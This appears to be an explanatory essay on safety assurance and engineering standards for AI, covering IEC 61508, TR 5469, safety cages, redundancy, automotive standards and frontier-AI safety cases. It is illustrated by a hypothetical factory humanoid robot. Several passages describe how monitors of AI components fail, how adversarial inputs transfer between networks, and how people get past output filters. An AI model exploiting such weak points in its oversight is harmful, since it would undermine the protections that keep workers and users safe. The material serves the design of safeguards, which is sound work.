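# Safety assurance and engineering standards for future AI systems whose form is not yet known

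## What it means to assure an AI system before its form is known

Safety assurance means establishing, with evidence that other people can check, whether a system is safe enough to use. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write agreed technical documents. Assurance organisations, such as DNV, Lloyd's Register or the German TÜV companies, examine systems or the firms that make them and vouch for what they find.

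Governments and customers now ask standards committees and assessors to write standards for AI systems and assess their safety, including systems that do not exist yet. By the time a committee finishes a standard based on today's AI models, the models on sale may work differently inside, have new capabilities, and control equipment that nobody had thought of connecting to them. An assessor who approves a machine this year may know that its maker will change the software next year.

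Assurance here means "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved", a definition from the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1 that Hafver (2025) uses in *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, a talk on DNV's method for AI. It applies to a specific claim, such as "this robot will not strike a worker in normal use", and never to a system in general. The confidence must also be justified. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), separates trust from trustworthiness. People can run a risk they cannot see by trusting a system that does not deserve it, or lose the benefit of one that does by distrusting it.

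### The decision to deploy

A deployment decision is a choice about whether to put a particular system to a particular use in a particular place. The developer first decides whether to release the system. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires the developer to assess what the system is for before selling it or putting it into service, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary of draft official guidelines. The operator, such as a factory owner, then decides whether to install it. For some products, a regulator or an independent body must also agree.

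Large developers divide the responsibility further. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a legal reading of the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. Providers who follow the code must assign four duties among their people: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance about it.

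The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) recommends that whoever decides whether to use an AI system consult widely and weigh its trustworthiness in context, along with its risks, costs and benefits. An assurance organisation supplies one part of that assessment. Its certificate may persuade the factory owner, who still makes the decision.

Some uncertainty at deployment is normal, even in mature engineering. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson give the example of the Space Shuttle, which flew with over 3,000 waivers on some 4,000 components in its most critical categories. Each waiver allowed flight although engineers had not fully resolved a potential problem. They argue that most high-risk systems would have to shut down if engineers had to resolve every uncertainty first.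 NASA lost two Shuttle crews, however, and the same three engineers trace both accidents to uncertainty in the engineering and in how people made engineering decisions. Engineers can inform the decision about how much uncertainty is acceptable, but they cannot settle it, because it also depends on moral and political judgement.

### Safety and reliability

Drafters of safety standards work from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, which defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be, and tolerable risk is the level that a society accepts in a given context, based on its current values. A safe system can therefore still carry some risk. Guide 51 describes the safe state as protection from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. For a system nobody has seen, the difficulty is in recognising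 its hazards.

NIST defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions. It takes this definition from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has spent decades arguing that neither property can stand in for the other. Her example of a reliable but unsafe system, in a column for Communications of the ACM, is a chemical plant that turns out its product without interruption while it pollutes the land around it. Every component works and the plant meets its production goal. The opposite case is easy to picture: a warehouse cart that halts whenever two of its sensors disagree, twenty times a shift, delivers very little and injures nobody. (This works because a stationary cart is harmless. An aircraft engine that stops at every doubt is both unreliable and unsafe.)

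The distinction between reliability and safety matters in practice for AI because most published results measure how often a model completes a task. A high success rate is evidence that the model is reliable under the test conditions. It is relevant to safety only if someone has also worked out which failures, and which successes, could hurt people.

Leveson goes further and argues that software cannot be unsafe at all, because only physical things can injure. She treats safety as a property of the whole system that the software controls. This view fits a robot well but a chatbot less obviously, because a model that only produces text can still help someone attack a computer network. Even then, the harm occurs through a larger system that includes the person and the network, so her practical advice still applies: an assessor who examines only the model cannot conclude that the system around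 it is safe.

### Who writes the requirements and who checks them

A standard is an agreed document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for an activity or its results. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, while "should" and "may" mark guidance. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

Writing a standard is a separate activity from checking that something meets it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The object assessed can be a product, a process, a data set, a person or an organisation, and testing and inspection are two ways of assessing it. Certification is written assurance from an independent body that the object meets the requirements. ISO issues no certificates, so nobody can truthfully claim certification "by ISO". Accreditation is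 formal recognition by another independent body that the certifier works to international standards, though a certifier can lawfully operate without it.

Standards bodies publish several kinds of document, and outsiders easily mistake one for another.

| Document | Content | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Information, such as survey data or the state of the art | None: it contains no requirements | ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI and functional safety |
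| Technical specification | Material on a subject still under development, or on which full agreement is not yet possible | Voluntary; may later become a full standard | ISO/IEC TS 5723, on trustworthiness |
| International standard | Agreed rules, guidelines or characteristics | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it | ISO/IEC 17000, on conformity assessment |
| Harmonised standard | A European standard that the European Commission requested in support of a law | Voluntary, but compliance brings a legal advantage once the Official Journal cites it | EN 18286:2026, on quality management for AI |

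ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI technologies by whether known methods can establish the properties that safety requires. Because it is a technical report, manufacturers can use it as guidance but cannot conform to it.

A harmonised standard has the strongest legal effect of the four. One of three recognised organisations, CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, writes it. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes its reference, authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission stresses that manufacturers can still prove compliance another way. The presumption also covers only what is in the standard's text. KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, warns in *Presumption of conformity* that even a standard cited in the Journal may omit aspects that matter.

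A harmonised standard under the AI Act can have a narrow effect. The Commission announced the citation of the first, EN 18286:2026, in October 2026. As the law firm Arthur Cox reported in *Horizon Scanner* (2026), it gives a presumption of compliance with Article 17, which concerns the provider's quality management. A robot maker could meet the standard in full without showing anything directly about whether its robot drops things.

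Many AI standards describe how to measure a risk but set no limit on it, which helps them last as the technology changes. *Role of Standards* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, points out that complying with such a standard does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A public authority has to set the limit in law and enforce it.

### What nobody knows about a future system

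Conformity assessment checks a product against requirements, which usually come from knowledge of the product. ISO/IEC give committees drafting a standard two options. The committee can assess the risks of "specific and known hazards" itself and write the results into a product standard, or it can leave the assessment to the standard's users, who identify the hazards of their own product. A committee can do little of the risk assessment itself when the system's form is unknown.

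In a hypothetical example, a car-parts factory buys a two-legged humanoid robot that carries crates, loads presses and shares the aisles with workers. A general-purpose model, which its developer did not build for factory work, turns camera images and spoken instructions into movements. A separate, simpler protective system halts the robot when a person comes too close, but it cannot just cut the power, because the robot would fall over. The robot's maker has gathered evidence about the robot with its present model. In two years, it plans to replace that model with one of a different design, which the supplier has not finished. The robot's body, the factory and the workers will stay the same.

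Engineers commonly examine a machine's internal design part by part, listing the ways each part can fail (a valve sticks, a sensor drifts) and asking what would follow. They need to know the parts to make this list. NIST's *Measure* notes that AI technologies bring failure modes that traditional software lacks, so the list is already longer for AI. A list that the maker drew up for the robot's present model may include faults the next model cannot have and miss faults that it can. Hazards depend less on the internal design than failure modes do. A falling robot can crush a foot regardless of what computes its steps, and Dulac and colleagues observe that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without foreseeing every cause of sinking.

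The system's abilities are a separate unknown, and they make it hard to complete the specification, the document in which engineers state, before building a system, what it must do. Developers of general-purpose models discover much of what a model can do only after training it. The factory can specify that the robot must load presses, but it cannot so easily rule out in advance that the next model will also understand a request to climb onto a press and clear a jam, and some worker in a hurry will make that request. By Leveson's account in Communications of the ACM, requirements are the worst place for a gap, because none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen in 40 years came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. Her evidence is one expert's reading of accident reports. Engineers also cannot compare a trained model's implementation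 with its requirements line by line, so implementation errors may prove more common than in her cases.

Assurance also depends on how and where people will use the system. A test plan samples those conditions, and NIST advises testers to pair any accuracy figure with test sets that represent them. Under Guide 51, drafters should also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and judge what is foreseeable partly from the collective experience of users, but a new kind of machine has no users yet. Leveson's standard warning about changes of setting is the inertial reference software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was safe there but led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite when engineers reused it in Ariane 5.

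Finally, the system may change after release, while a test report describes only the version tested. Change also matters in law. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the Act's postponed obligations begin comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Somebody must therefore decide which changes are significant. Yet in Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, an account of a standards summit in Glasgow, assurers report that most of their work happens before deployment and that monitoring afterwards is the service clients request least.

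These unknowns can occur separately. A welding controller that its maker retrains every week has a known design, one narrow ability and a familiar setting, so only its version is uncertain. With the humanoid's new model, all of the unknowns occur together.

It also leaves the assessor with nothing to examine. The CDEI borrowed five elements of an assurance engagement from accountancy: three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. The subject matter must be something identifiable that assessors can evaluate consistently, and the robot's next model is not yet such a thing. Any assurance given now has to cover something that already exists, such as the hazards of the robot's body, the procedure for changing the model, or the company that will carry out the change.

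### Five views and four questions

Functional-safety engineers, who design protective systems such as the robot's stop, would extend their standards, including the graded safety integrity levels, to cover AI. Advocates of the safety case would state the result the robot must achieve and require its maker to argue, with evidence, that it does. Practitioners of technology qualification would separate what is new in the robot from what is proven and build evidence for each new element step by step. Supporters of management-system standards would assess the maker's organisation and processes, which will outlast the model. The most cautious would keep the robot out of the factory until it is proven safe.

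They disagree about how much anyone can learn from tests before release, and whether assurance can keep up with a system that changes once in use. Two other open questions are whether standards bodies can finish a standard before the systems it should cover are already in use, and who knows enough about these systems to judge them while being independent enough of their makers for their judgement to be credible.

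## Extending functional safety standards to AI

Functional-safety engineers separate a machine's controller, which makes the machine do its job, from its protective system, which stops it from hurting anyone. In a boiler, a thermostat regulates the burner, and a separate valve opens if the pressure climbs too high. Because the valve doesn't depend on the thermostat, it will still open if the owner replaces the thermostat with a far more complex one.

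Two international committees want to allow each AI technology in safety-related systems once methods exist to establish the properties that safety requires. One is IEC's subcommittee SC 65A, which maintains IEC 61508, the basic functional safety standard for all industries. The standard's third edition is due under the title *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The other is SC 42, a joint ISO and IEC committee that writes standards on AI. They argue that a machine's hazards determine how much protection it needs, so the requirement is the same whether the protective system consists of relays, ordinary software or a neural network. Engineers moved from relays to software on the same terms, once they had methods for avoiding software faults. The committees can set this condition now, without knowing what the future technology will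 be.

### How IEC 61508 limits risk

Engineers who follow IEC 61508 begin with the "equipment under control", such as a press, a boiler or a robot. They list the events in which it could hurt someone, estimate how often each would happen and how bad it would be, and compare the result with the tolerable risk. They first try to design the hazard out, then add guards and protective devices, which are the part functional safety covers, and finally warn users about any remaining risk.

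Each safety function deals with one specific hazardous event, and the engineers decide how rarely it may fail dangerously, meaning in a way that leaves people unprotected. The answer determines its safety integrity level (SIL). IEC 61508-1, in the 2010 edition, sets these bands:

| SIL | Function needed at most once a year: average probability of dangerous failure per demand | Function needed more often or continuously: average dangerous failures per hour |
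|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose a tank would burst once in ten years without protection, and the tolerable rate is once in 5,000 years. The relief valve must cut the rate by a factor of 500, so it may fail on no more than one demand in 500, or 0.002, which is in the SIL 2 band. A robot's protective stop acts many times a shift, so its limit is a rate of failure per hour. At SIL 2, it must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. That is about 114 years of continuous running, far longer than anyone can test one robot.

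Engineers can calculate such figures for hardware because its components wear out at measurable rates. Software does not wear out, and its faults are systematic, which means that the same circumstances produce the same failure every time until somebody corrects the design. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) explains that the standard therefore sets a maximum failure probability for random faults and prescribes development methods against systematic ones. These methods, which are stricter at higher SILs, include tracing each safety requirement to the code that implements it, restricting the programming language, and checking how much of the code the tests have exercised.

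This part of the approach does not work for machine learning, because a developer who trains a network selects data instead of writing a specification, and so has no individual requirements to trace. The 2010 edition offers little guidance on this. Its software tables include only one AI technique, the use of AI to correct faults, which is graded "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards.

### Grading the technology and its use

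SC 42 took up the problem in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the technical report known as TR 5469. (The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).) One of the report's two scales, the usage level, expresses how much influence the AI has on a safety function. The illustrations below apply the levels to the humanoid robot in the car-parts factory.

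| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and able to make the function's decisions automatically | A network decides when a person is close enough for the robot to stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but unable to make those decisions | A network looks for signs of wear in the stop's sensors |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the stop's control program |
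| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decision by the function | An AI tool proposes test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model's way of walking changes how often the stop has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A scheduling program runs in a sandbox with no connection to the stop |

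The technology class indicates whether there are known methods for establishing the required properties. In class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. In class II, they cover part of the work, and engineers can identify other methods for the rest. In class III, neither the existing standards nor any other known methods are adequate. A single product usually contains components from more than one class. The program libraries that do a neural network's arithmetic are ordinary code and belong in class I, while the trained network is more likely to fall in class II or III. A simple formula whose parameters an engineer has set by hand is also class I.

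TR 5469 combines the scales in a table, which it offers as an example of a classification:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Existing risk-reduction concepts can apply | Existing concepts, with an appropriate set of additional requirements for the level | No adequate properties and methods known at publication | Before operation only |
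| D | Existing risk-reduction concepts can apply | As for class I | As for class I | During operation possible |

The upper five levels have the same entry for class III, so the table treats a class III tool that only proposes test cases the same as a class III network that controls the stop. This seems harsh, since an engineer can read the test cases and throw out the bad ones. The table also restricts learning during operation to level D, because a system that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour its developers tested.

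Class III reflects what was known on a given date, in this case January 2024, so a technology can leave the class without changing. If researchers learn to explain a trained network's behaviour completely, engineers can treat it as class I. This is the scheme's best feature for systems that do not exist yet, because the rule stays the same as the evidence changes, whereas a list of approved technologies would need revising with every invention. The rule also places the newest technologies in class III, which is unwelcome because they are the ones customers most want to buy.

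### Turning a property into evidence

Most of the work is in class II, where someone has to decide which additional methods are enough. TR 5469's "three-stage realisation principle" divides an AI system into acquiring data, drawing knowledge from the data and from human experts, and processing new inputs into outputs. For a neural network, these stages are collecting images, training, and running the trained network. At each stage, the developer names the properties the system needs, breaks each property into topics, picks methods for each topic, and sets the criteria for accepting the results. An overall argument then has to connect those criteria to a general rule for acceptable risk, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable.

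One of its worked examples is a mobile robot that carries materials around a warehouse. Cameras feed a neural network that estimates the distance to everything in the picture. Ordinary software turns the estimate into a three-dimensional view, checks whether anyone is too close, and stops the motor if so. The drafters rate the network A1. Among other properties, they require it to be robust to ageing equipment and to domain shift, meaning that it must still work in a warehouse unlike the one in its training images. For verifiability, the developer has to define a correct output, choose the range of inputs to evaluate, measure errors from single pixels up to the whole data set, relate those measurements to existing standards for safety sensors, and decide in advance when testing may stop. The drafters conclude that the network is class II because methods exist for every required property.

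However, they work through only one property at one stage, and they do not specify what error rate would be low enough. The example demonstrates a way of reasoning but does not show that a particular network has met SIL 2.

The advice on test data is more definite. The developer starts from the hazard analysis and checks that the data includes every hazardous scenario, with its reasonable variations. The humanoid's test pictures, for example, need to show people standing in front of it, a worker kneeling to pick up a bolt, one half hidden by a crate, and one under a failing lamp. The data must be large and varied enough for the states the trained system can be in, and the results must stay stable under changes that a person would consider immaterial. Even then, the developer gets a statistical confidence interval for the error rate, not a hard upper bound, and the interval is valid only if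 conditions in service resemble the test data.

### Protective designs around an AI component

TR 5469 treats a sound architecture as preferable to improving the AI alone, and describes three protective designs.

The simplest safeguard is a back-up that contains no AI. A monitor checks the AI component's inputs, outputs or internal state, and switches control to the back-up when something looks unsafe. The back-up can be a less capable controller, or it can turn off the power. The monitor is the weak point. If it relies on a neural network's confidence score, it may miss an error, because a network can be confident and wrong. It must also switch early enough for the machine to reach a safe state, since a heavy arm moving at full speed takes time to stop.

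Supervision leaves the AI in charge but keeps it within safe limits. A conventional safety function, sometimes called a safety cage, determines which commands are acceptable in the present situation and blocks or trims the others. Fixed limits on each command are easy to build but work poorly for moving machinery, because a command that is harmless now can make a collision unavoidable a second later. Control engineers address this problem with barrier functions, which they use to calculate a region of positions and speeds from which a known control action can always keep the machine safe. The safety function takes over before the machine leaves that region. If the engineers set the limits too tightly, the safety function ends up determining the machine's behaviour and the AI adds nothing.

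With redundancy, several AI components do the same job and a voter compares their answers. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation of the draft, reserved redundancy for cases where neither a back-up nor safe limits are available. The published text drops this order of preference and allows engineers to combine the designs or rely on one.

There is good reason to keep redundancy for last, because redundant networks can fail together. If each of two networks misses one person in a thousand and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same person once in a million. If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, such as a posture absent from both sets of training images, both miss the same person about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. SC 42's drafters recommend using different teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors to keep the causes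 separate. But their literature review includes findings that inputs crafted to fool one network often fool networks of a different design, and that combining varied networks does not always help.

### The factory robot, classified twice

If the humanoid's general-purpose model handles protective stopping along with its other work, its usage level is A1, the same as that of the warehouse robot's network.

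The class is harder to settle. The warehouse network outputs only a set of distances, which a tester can check with a tape measure. The humanoid's model produces movements, and which movement is correct near a person depends on the task. A tester would have to show that no instruction, however a worker phrases it, leads the robot to keep walking. Engineers design each protective measure in ordinary safety software so that they can check it separately, but in a trained network, data added to deal with one risk can disturb the handling of another. Teaching the robot to load a new press, for example, might change when it stops for people. Class III is therefore more defensible than class II, although an optimistic developer could claim class II by listing research methods for each of these problems. For A1, class III means that no adequate methods were known at publication. The assessor's decision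 covers only this model, so the maker has to repeat the whole analysis for the replacement in two years.

Now suppose the stop is a separate system, with its own laser scanners, conventional logic and connection to the motors. Engineers can design it under existing standards and assign it a safety integrity level (SIL). They do not need to know how the model recognises people, because the stop does not depend on it. When the new model arrives, the maker checks that the machine still stays within the limits the stop was designed for, such as top speed and heaviest load. The safety argument does not need to cover the network's internal design.

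The model's usage level is then D, or perhaps C. Level D requires that the AI have no effect on the safety function. TR 5469 gives an AI that changes how often a safety system has to act as an example of level C, and a model that walks towards people more often does this. The level matters because a class III model is acceptable at level D, but no adequate methods are known for one at level C. The engineers can argue for level D by designing the stop as if people were always in the way. The stop's SIL limit is then a number of dangerous failures per hour, which does not depend on how often the model triggers a stop. The engineers also have to use means outside the model to keep it within the assumed speed and load.

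Designers can easily overlook an AI system's indirect effect on a separate safety system. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system that predicts the spread of leaking gas for human operators, alongside an independent conventional emergency shutdown. Its designers rate the AI level D and note that this rating would also permit them to update the model online. The shutdown works without the AI, but if operators trust a wrong forecast and delay closing a valve, the shutdown has to act more often, which suggests level C.

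Balance is the most serious threat to the separation in the humanoid, because a humanoid that loses power can fall on the person it has stopped for. If the stop relies on the general-purpose model to keep the robot upright, the model is part of the safety function and returns to level A1. The maker needs a separate balance controller that can take over the motors, or a body that folds into a stable crouch when it loses power.

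A protective system can also fail when the robot's speed changes. Suppose a worker approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the robot walks at 1 metre per second, and stopping takes half a second. Assuming both move at full speed until the robot stops, the gap closes by 1.3 metres, so the scanners must detect the worker from farther away than that. If the next model walks at 2 metres per second and needs 0.8 seconds to halt without toppling, the gap closes by 2.9 metres, and the same protective system no longer protects the worker. A separate speed limiter would prevent this.

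The model and the stop may also share a component that can fail, such as a power supply or a computer. IEC's 2025 draft of the software part of IEC 61508 has an annex on keeping programs on one computer from interfering with each other. It covers spatial independence (one program must not overwrite another's data) and temporal independence (one program must not take the processor time another needs). The third edition also adds requirements on common cause failures to the hardware part, according to IEC's summary of the changes. The separation would also break in software if the model could switch on muting, a function that temporarily suspends a protective stop so that goods can pass.

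The stop also covers only one hazardous event. It doesn't address a crate slipping from the robot's hands, or the robot loading a part crookedly into the press. Each of those events needs its own safety function with its own safe state, which engineers can design only if they have thought of the event.

### The third edition and the first requirements for AI

Two sets of documents are meant to supply the requirements that TR 5469 lacks. The final vote on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, when IEC's project entry still listed it as in development. The 61508 Association, an industry group that nominates experts to the British committee, gives early 2027 as the expected date on its *Standards Development* page.

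The new edition refers to AI as a "software technology class", with the same three classes. The draft of Part 1 that BSI, the British standards body, opened for comment in 2025 applies to class I, and to class II in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note, which allows SILs for the hardware that runs such software, so a chip could have a SIL even if the network running on it had none.

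BSI's posted draft of Part 3, on software, has a different sentence, which applies the part to class I and then mentions classes II and III without a verb, so a reader cannot tell whether they are included. IEC's summaries of the final text do not resolve this. The summary for Part 1 describes a clarification of scope, some requirements in the hazard analysis and references to outside guidance. The one for Part 3 mentions "data driven systems", but in IEC 61508 this is an old term for software that engineers configure with data, and has little to do with machine learning. Anyone planning a class III component will have to read the scope clauses of the published edition before relying on it. The Part 3 summary does include new requirements on regression testing, which a maker will need when replacing a robot's model. Developers repeat these tests after a change to check that what used to work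 still does.

The detailed treatment of class II belongs in TS 22440. SC 42 and SC 65A are writing it together because existing cross-industry safety standards do not comprehensively address AI, according to a BSI proposal for the work. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. Like TR 5469, the series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional protection around AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a development tool. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2 adds that it applies to all types of AI technology unless it specifies otherwise. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, describes that part as a companion to the applicable functional safety standards.

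The series was in draft in 2026. The comment period on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed in April, and the designers of the hydrogen system still cited TS 22440 as a committee draft in October. If Part 1 of IEC 61508 is published with the 2025 wording, its route for class II will depend on a document that may not be out yet.

### Road vehicles and aircraft

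Car makers met the limits of fault-based safety before most industries did. A camera system can miss a person in a wheelchair even when every component works, because its designers never gave it an adequate way to recognise wheelchair users. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, covers faults, while ISO 21448 covers inadequacies like this one, which engineers call functional insufficiencies. ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, and developers work to make both known and unknown hazardous situations rarer.

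ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of an AI component that estimates a battery's charge, shows how the three documents fit together. Engineers follow the ISO 26262 development cycle, add a step to allocate safety requirements to the AI system, and apply ISO 21448 when the function uses complex sensors such as cameras or radar. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists several sources for these requirements, including the definition of the inputs the system may receive, the safety analyses, and insufficiencies found in operation. Using operational findings to update the specification suits AI because nobody can list all its weaknesses in advance.

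The hardest step, which comes before any of this, is converting the tolerable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, such as an error rate. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that this has already been done. That assumption may not hold for Level 3 systems, which drive the car under limited conditions and hand back to the driver on request. A regulator might accept a certain number of serious injuries per million hours of driving, but that number alone does not determine how many pedestrians the camera network may miss, which also depends on the other sensors, the brakes and how often people step into the road. The warehouse example in TR 5469 also lacks an error rate at this step. The framework's results do give the committees some support, because its statistical methods proved largely usable with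 any underlying technology, though machine learning requires extra care.

The methods are also unfinished. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of standards and regulation, found that an ISO/IEC specification on verifying and validating AI systems was still under development.

In aviation, engineers assign each function an assurance level according to how severe its failure would be. Aviation software rules, like those of IEC 61508-3, rely on tracing code to requirements, so trained networks raise the same difficulty. Egawa and Mariani list the industry's response, a process standard for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use AI. The American engineering society SAE and the European body EUROCAE are producing it jointly, as ARP6983 and ED-324. Such a standard can give designers an orderly way to build evidence about a network, but it does not supply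 a safe state. An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for an engineer, so any back-up to an AI pilot has to be able to fly and land the aircraft.

### AI with no machine to protect against

Critics can point out that the approach needs a piece of equipment, a list of hazardous events and a safe state, and that general-purpose AI may have none of these. SC 42's drafters partly concede this. They write that AI development can begin with vague specifications or goals, and that this vagueness is likely to undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety, because the meaning of "safety function" depends on the specification.

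The objection is weak for the factory robot, which has a known weight, reach and top speed and can injure only people in a known building. The factory can assure the installed robot without making any claim about the model in general. The hazard list may still be incomplete, since the next model may attempt things nobody planned for. Physical limits on where the robot can go help with hazards the engineers did not foresee.

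A model that operates computers is a harder case. If it manages a company's orders and payments, an engineer could treat the company's accounts as the equipment and "no further access" as the safe state. But stopping halfway through a batch of payments may leave things worse than finishing would, and the possible harmful actions include anything one can do with a computer. IEC 61508 also defines harm as injury, or damage to health, property or the environment, so the engineer must decide whether a lost payment or a leaked file counts.

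*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measurements for such agents that could serve as evidence in a functional safety analysis, including how often an agent takes an unsafe action, whether it asks for confirmation first, and whether a person can interrupt it. Interruptibility corresponds to the ability to reach a safe state, and confirmation is a form of supervision. The unsafe-action rate resembles a failure rate, but a rate that seems low per task can still exceed the hourly limit for SIL 1. An agent that takes one unsafe action in 10,000 tasks, and completes twenty tasks an hour, takes 0.002 unsafe actions an hour. Even if only one in a hundred of them were dangerous, the rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, twice the upper limit for SIL 1. Human confirmation may not reduce the rate enough, because the person can miss the danger. TR 5469 gives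 the example of a driver who has not noticed black ice and takes over from an automated car because its caution seems pointless.

The functional safety approach hardly applies to a model that only answers questions. If its answer helps someone break into a hospital's network, switching the model off afterwards does not restore a safe state. A filter on the model's answers resembles a protective device, but people deliberately try to get past it. IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious action when they analyse hazards, but leaves the defences to security standards. The hospital can still use functional safety methods to protect its own equipment, such as a separate limit on the dose an infusion pump will deliver, whatever commands reach it over the network.

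## Stating the goal and requiring a safety case

Functional safety standards prescribe methods, so they are of little help when nobody knows an adequate method, as with class III technology in TR 5469. Advocates of the safety case want the regulator or standards committee to state only the required result, such as an acceptably low risk of injury, and let the developer choose the means. Because the requirement names no technology, it can stay the same when the technology changes, although the developer has to rewrite the safety case.

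*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts how British regulators adopted this approach after a series of disasters. They applied it to the nuclear industry from 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, then to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and to high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people. They reasoned that the firms building and running a system know best how to make it safe, and that detailed rules fall behind in a fast-changing industry. Habli's group, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, now advocates the method for AI.

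Detailed rules rest on an argument too. According to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, a committee debating which evidence to demand is in effect building a generic safety case for a whole class of systems. It usually doesn't write the argument down, so when the technology changes, nobody can check which of its reasons still hold. For example, requiring tests to exercise every branch of a program makes sense for ordinary software, because the branches contain the decisions. But the program that runs a neural network has so few branches that a single input image may exercise them all, so passing the test shows almost nothing about the network's decisions.

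### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The examples below come from its sketch of a safety case for a general-purpose model that anyone can use online.

| Part | What the developer has to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What counts as safe enough | A chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths |
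| Argument | Why the evidence shows that the system meets the objective | The model stays below every limit set for dangerous capabilities, and a model below those limits cannot cause such an event |
| Evidence | Test results, expert judgement and records | Capability tests, reports from outside testers who tried to misuse the model, forecasts of later improvements |
| Scope | The conditions under which the argument holds | Access only through the developer's own interface, until improvements use up a stated margin |

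The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Nobody can test directly for a one-in-ten-million chance, so the developer has to explain how the test results support the objective, and the reviewer will spend most of the time checking that reasoning.

Safety engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The top element is a goal, which is a claim such as "the robot does not injure a worker by contact". A strategy describes how the engineer breaks the goal down, for example by taking each kind of contact in turn. Context boxes hold definitions and assumptions. The lowest goals link to "solutions", which are references to test reports or other data, not claims. A small black square on a link refers to a separate argument about how far to trust that link. Another symbol marks a goal that nobody has supported yet, so an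 assessor can find gaps by looking at the diagram. In a related notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence, engineers must state why the evidence supports each claim.

UL 4600, the American standard for self-driving vehicles published as UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), applies the idea to a whole industry. It requires a safety case covering the vehicle and everything else that contributes to its safety, and assessors check that the case is reasonably complete and well formed. It makes a few practices compulsory, such as keeping a log of hazards. "We're not standardizing the product", said Phil Koopman, an engineer who helped to write it, in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. A car maker could replace its driving software with something nobody has invented yet and still use the same standard. UL sets no pass mark and no acceptable level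 of risk, so a public authority still has to set a limit on risk, as it does with other standards that lack one.

### Why "the model is too weak to cause harm" expires

Buhl and colleagues, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The developer writes the case before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and the company's board or a regulator decides. The researchers prefer this approach to detailed rules because experts are unsure which precautions work, rules are slow to change, and developers know far more about their models than regulators do.

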